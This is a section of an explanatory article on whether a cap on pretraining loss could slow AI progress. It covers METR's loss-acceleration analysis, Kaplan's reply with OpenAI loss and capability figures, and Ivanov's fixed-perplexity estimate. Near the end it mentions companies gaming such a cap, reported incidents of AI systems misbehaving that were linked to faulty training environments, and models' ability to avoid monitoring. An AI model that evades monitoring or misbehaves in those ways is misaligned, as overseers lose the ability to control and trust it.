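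Small differences in loss may also matter more as models improve. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the entropy of the test data, which is the lowest loss any model can reach. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years, and at the later rate less than nine months. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped bringing gains.

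The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is partly an artefact of the measurement. One concern is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. thezvi doubts that the bend is an artefact but notes that OpenAI used little test data and the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for perplexity as a measure of ability. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's models made little progress in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They became far more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning.

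### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, by now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in December 2026 by publishing his own company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as his work in 2020 would suggest, but he sees serious problems with using it as a limit. To show what it misses, he set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the capability scores, and a column by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, adds the losses:

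| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, which made them far more capable but hardly changed their loss. GPT-4.5, which is mainly a larger pretrained model, predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on how low loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, although their scores rose from 130 to 140.

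These figures are consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who compared models before any such training. GPT-4.5 also scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, which fits the view that better prediction helps when developers do little else differently. Loss also continued to matter at Anthropic. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

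Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily stay within a limit on loss by changing its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones. The problem doesn't arise in a compression contest, where everyone wants the lowest score.

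Ivanov also estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The test texts were newer than all the models' training data, and he corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from its loss and release date.

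Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So if pretraining stopped improving, progress would continue at about 52% of its current pace, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which is some evidence against Ord's worry about code, at least for open models.

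By this estimate, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, and the figure covers a period with no such limit. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would probably put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown might be smaller.

Kaplan's third objection is that this shift could also make AI more dangerous. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Kaplan wants developers to track a model's loss, its ability after all its training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.
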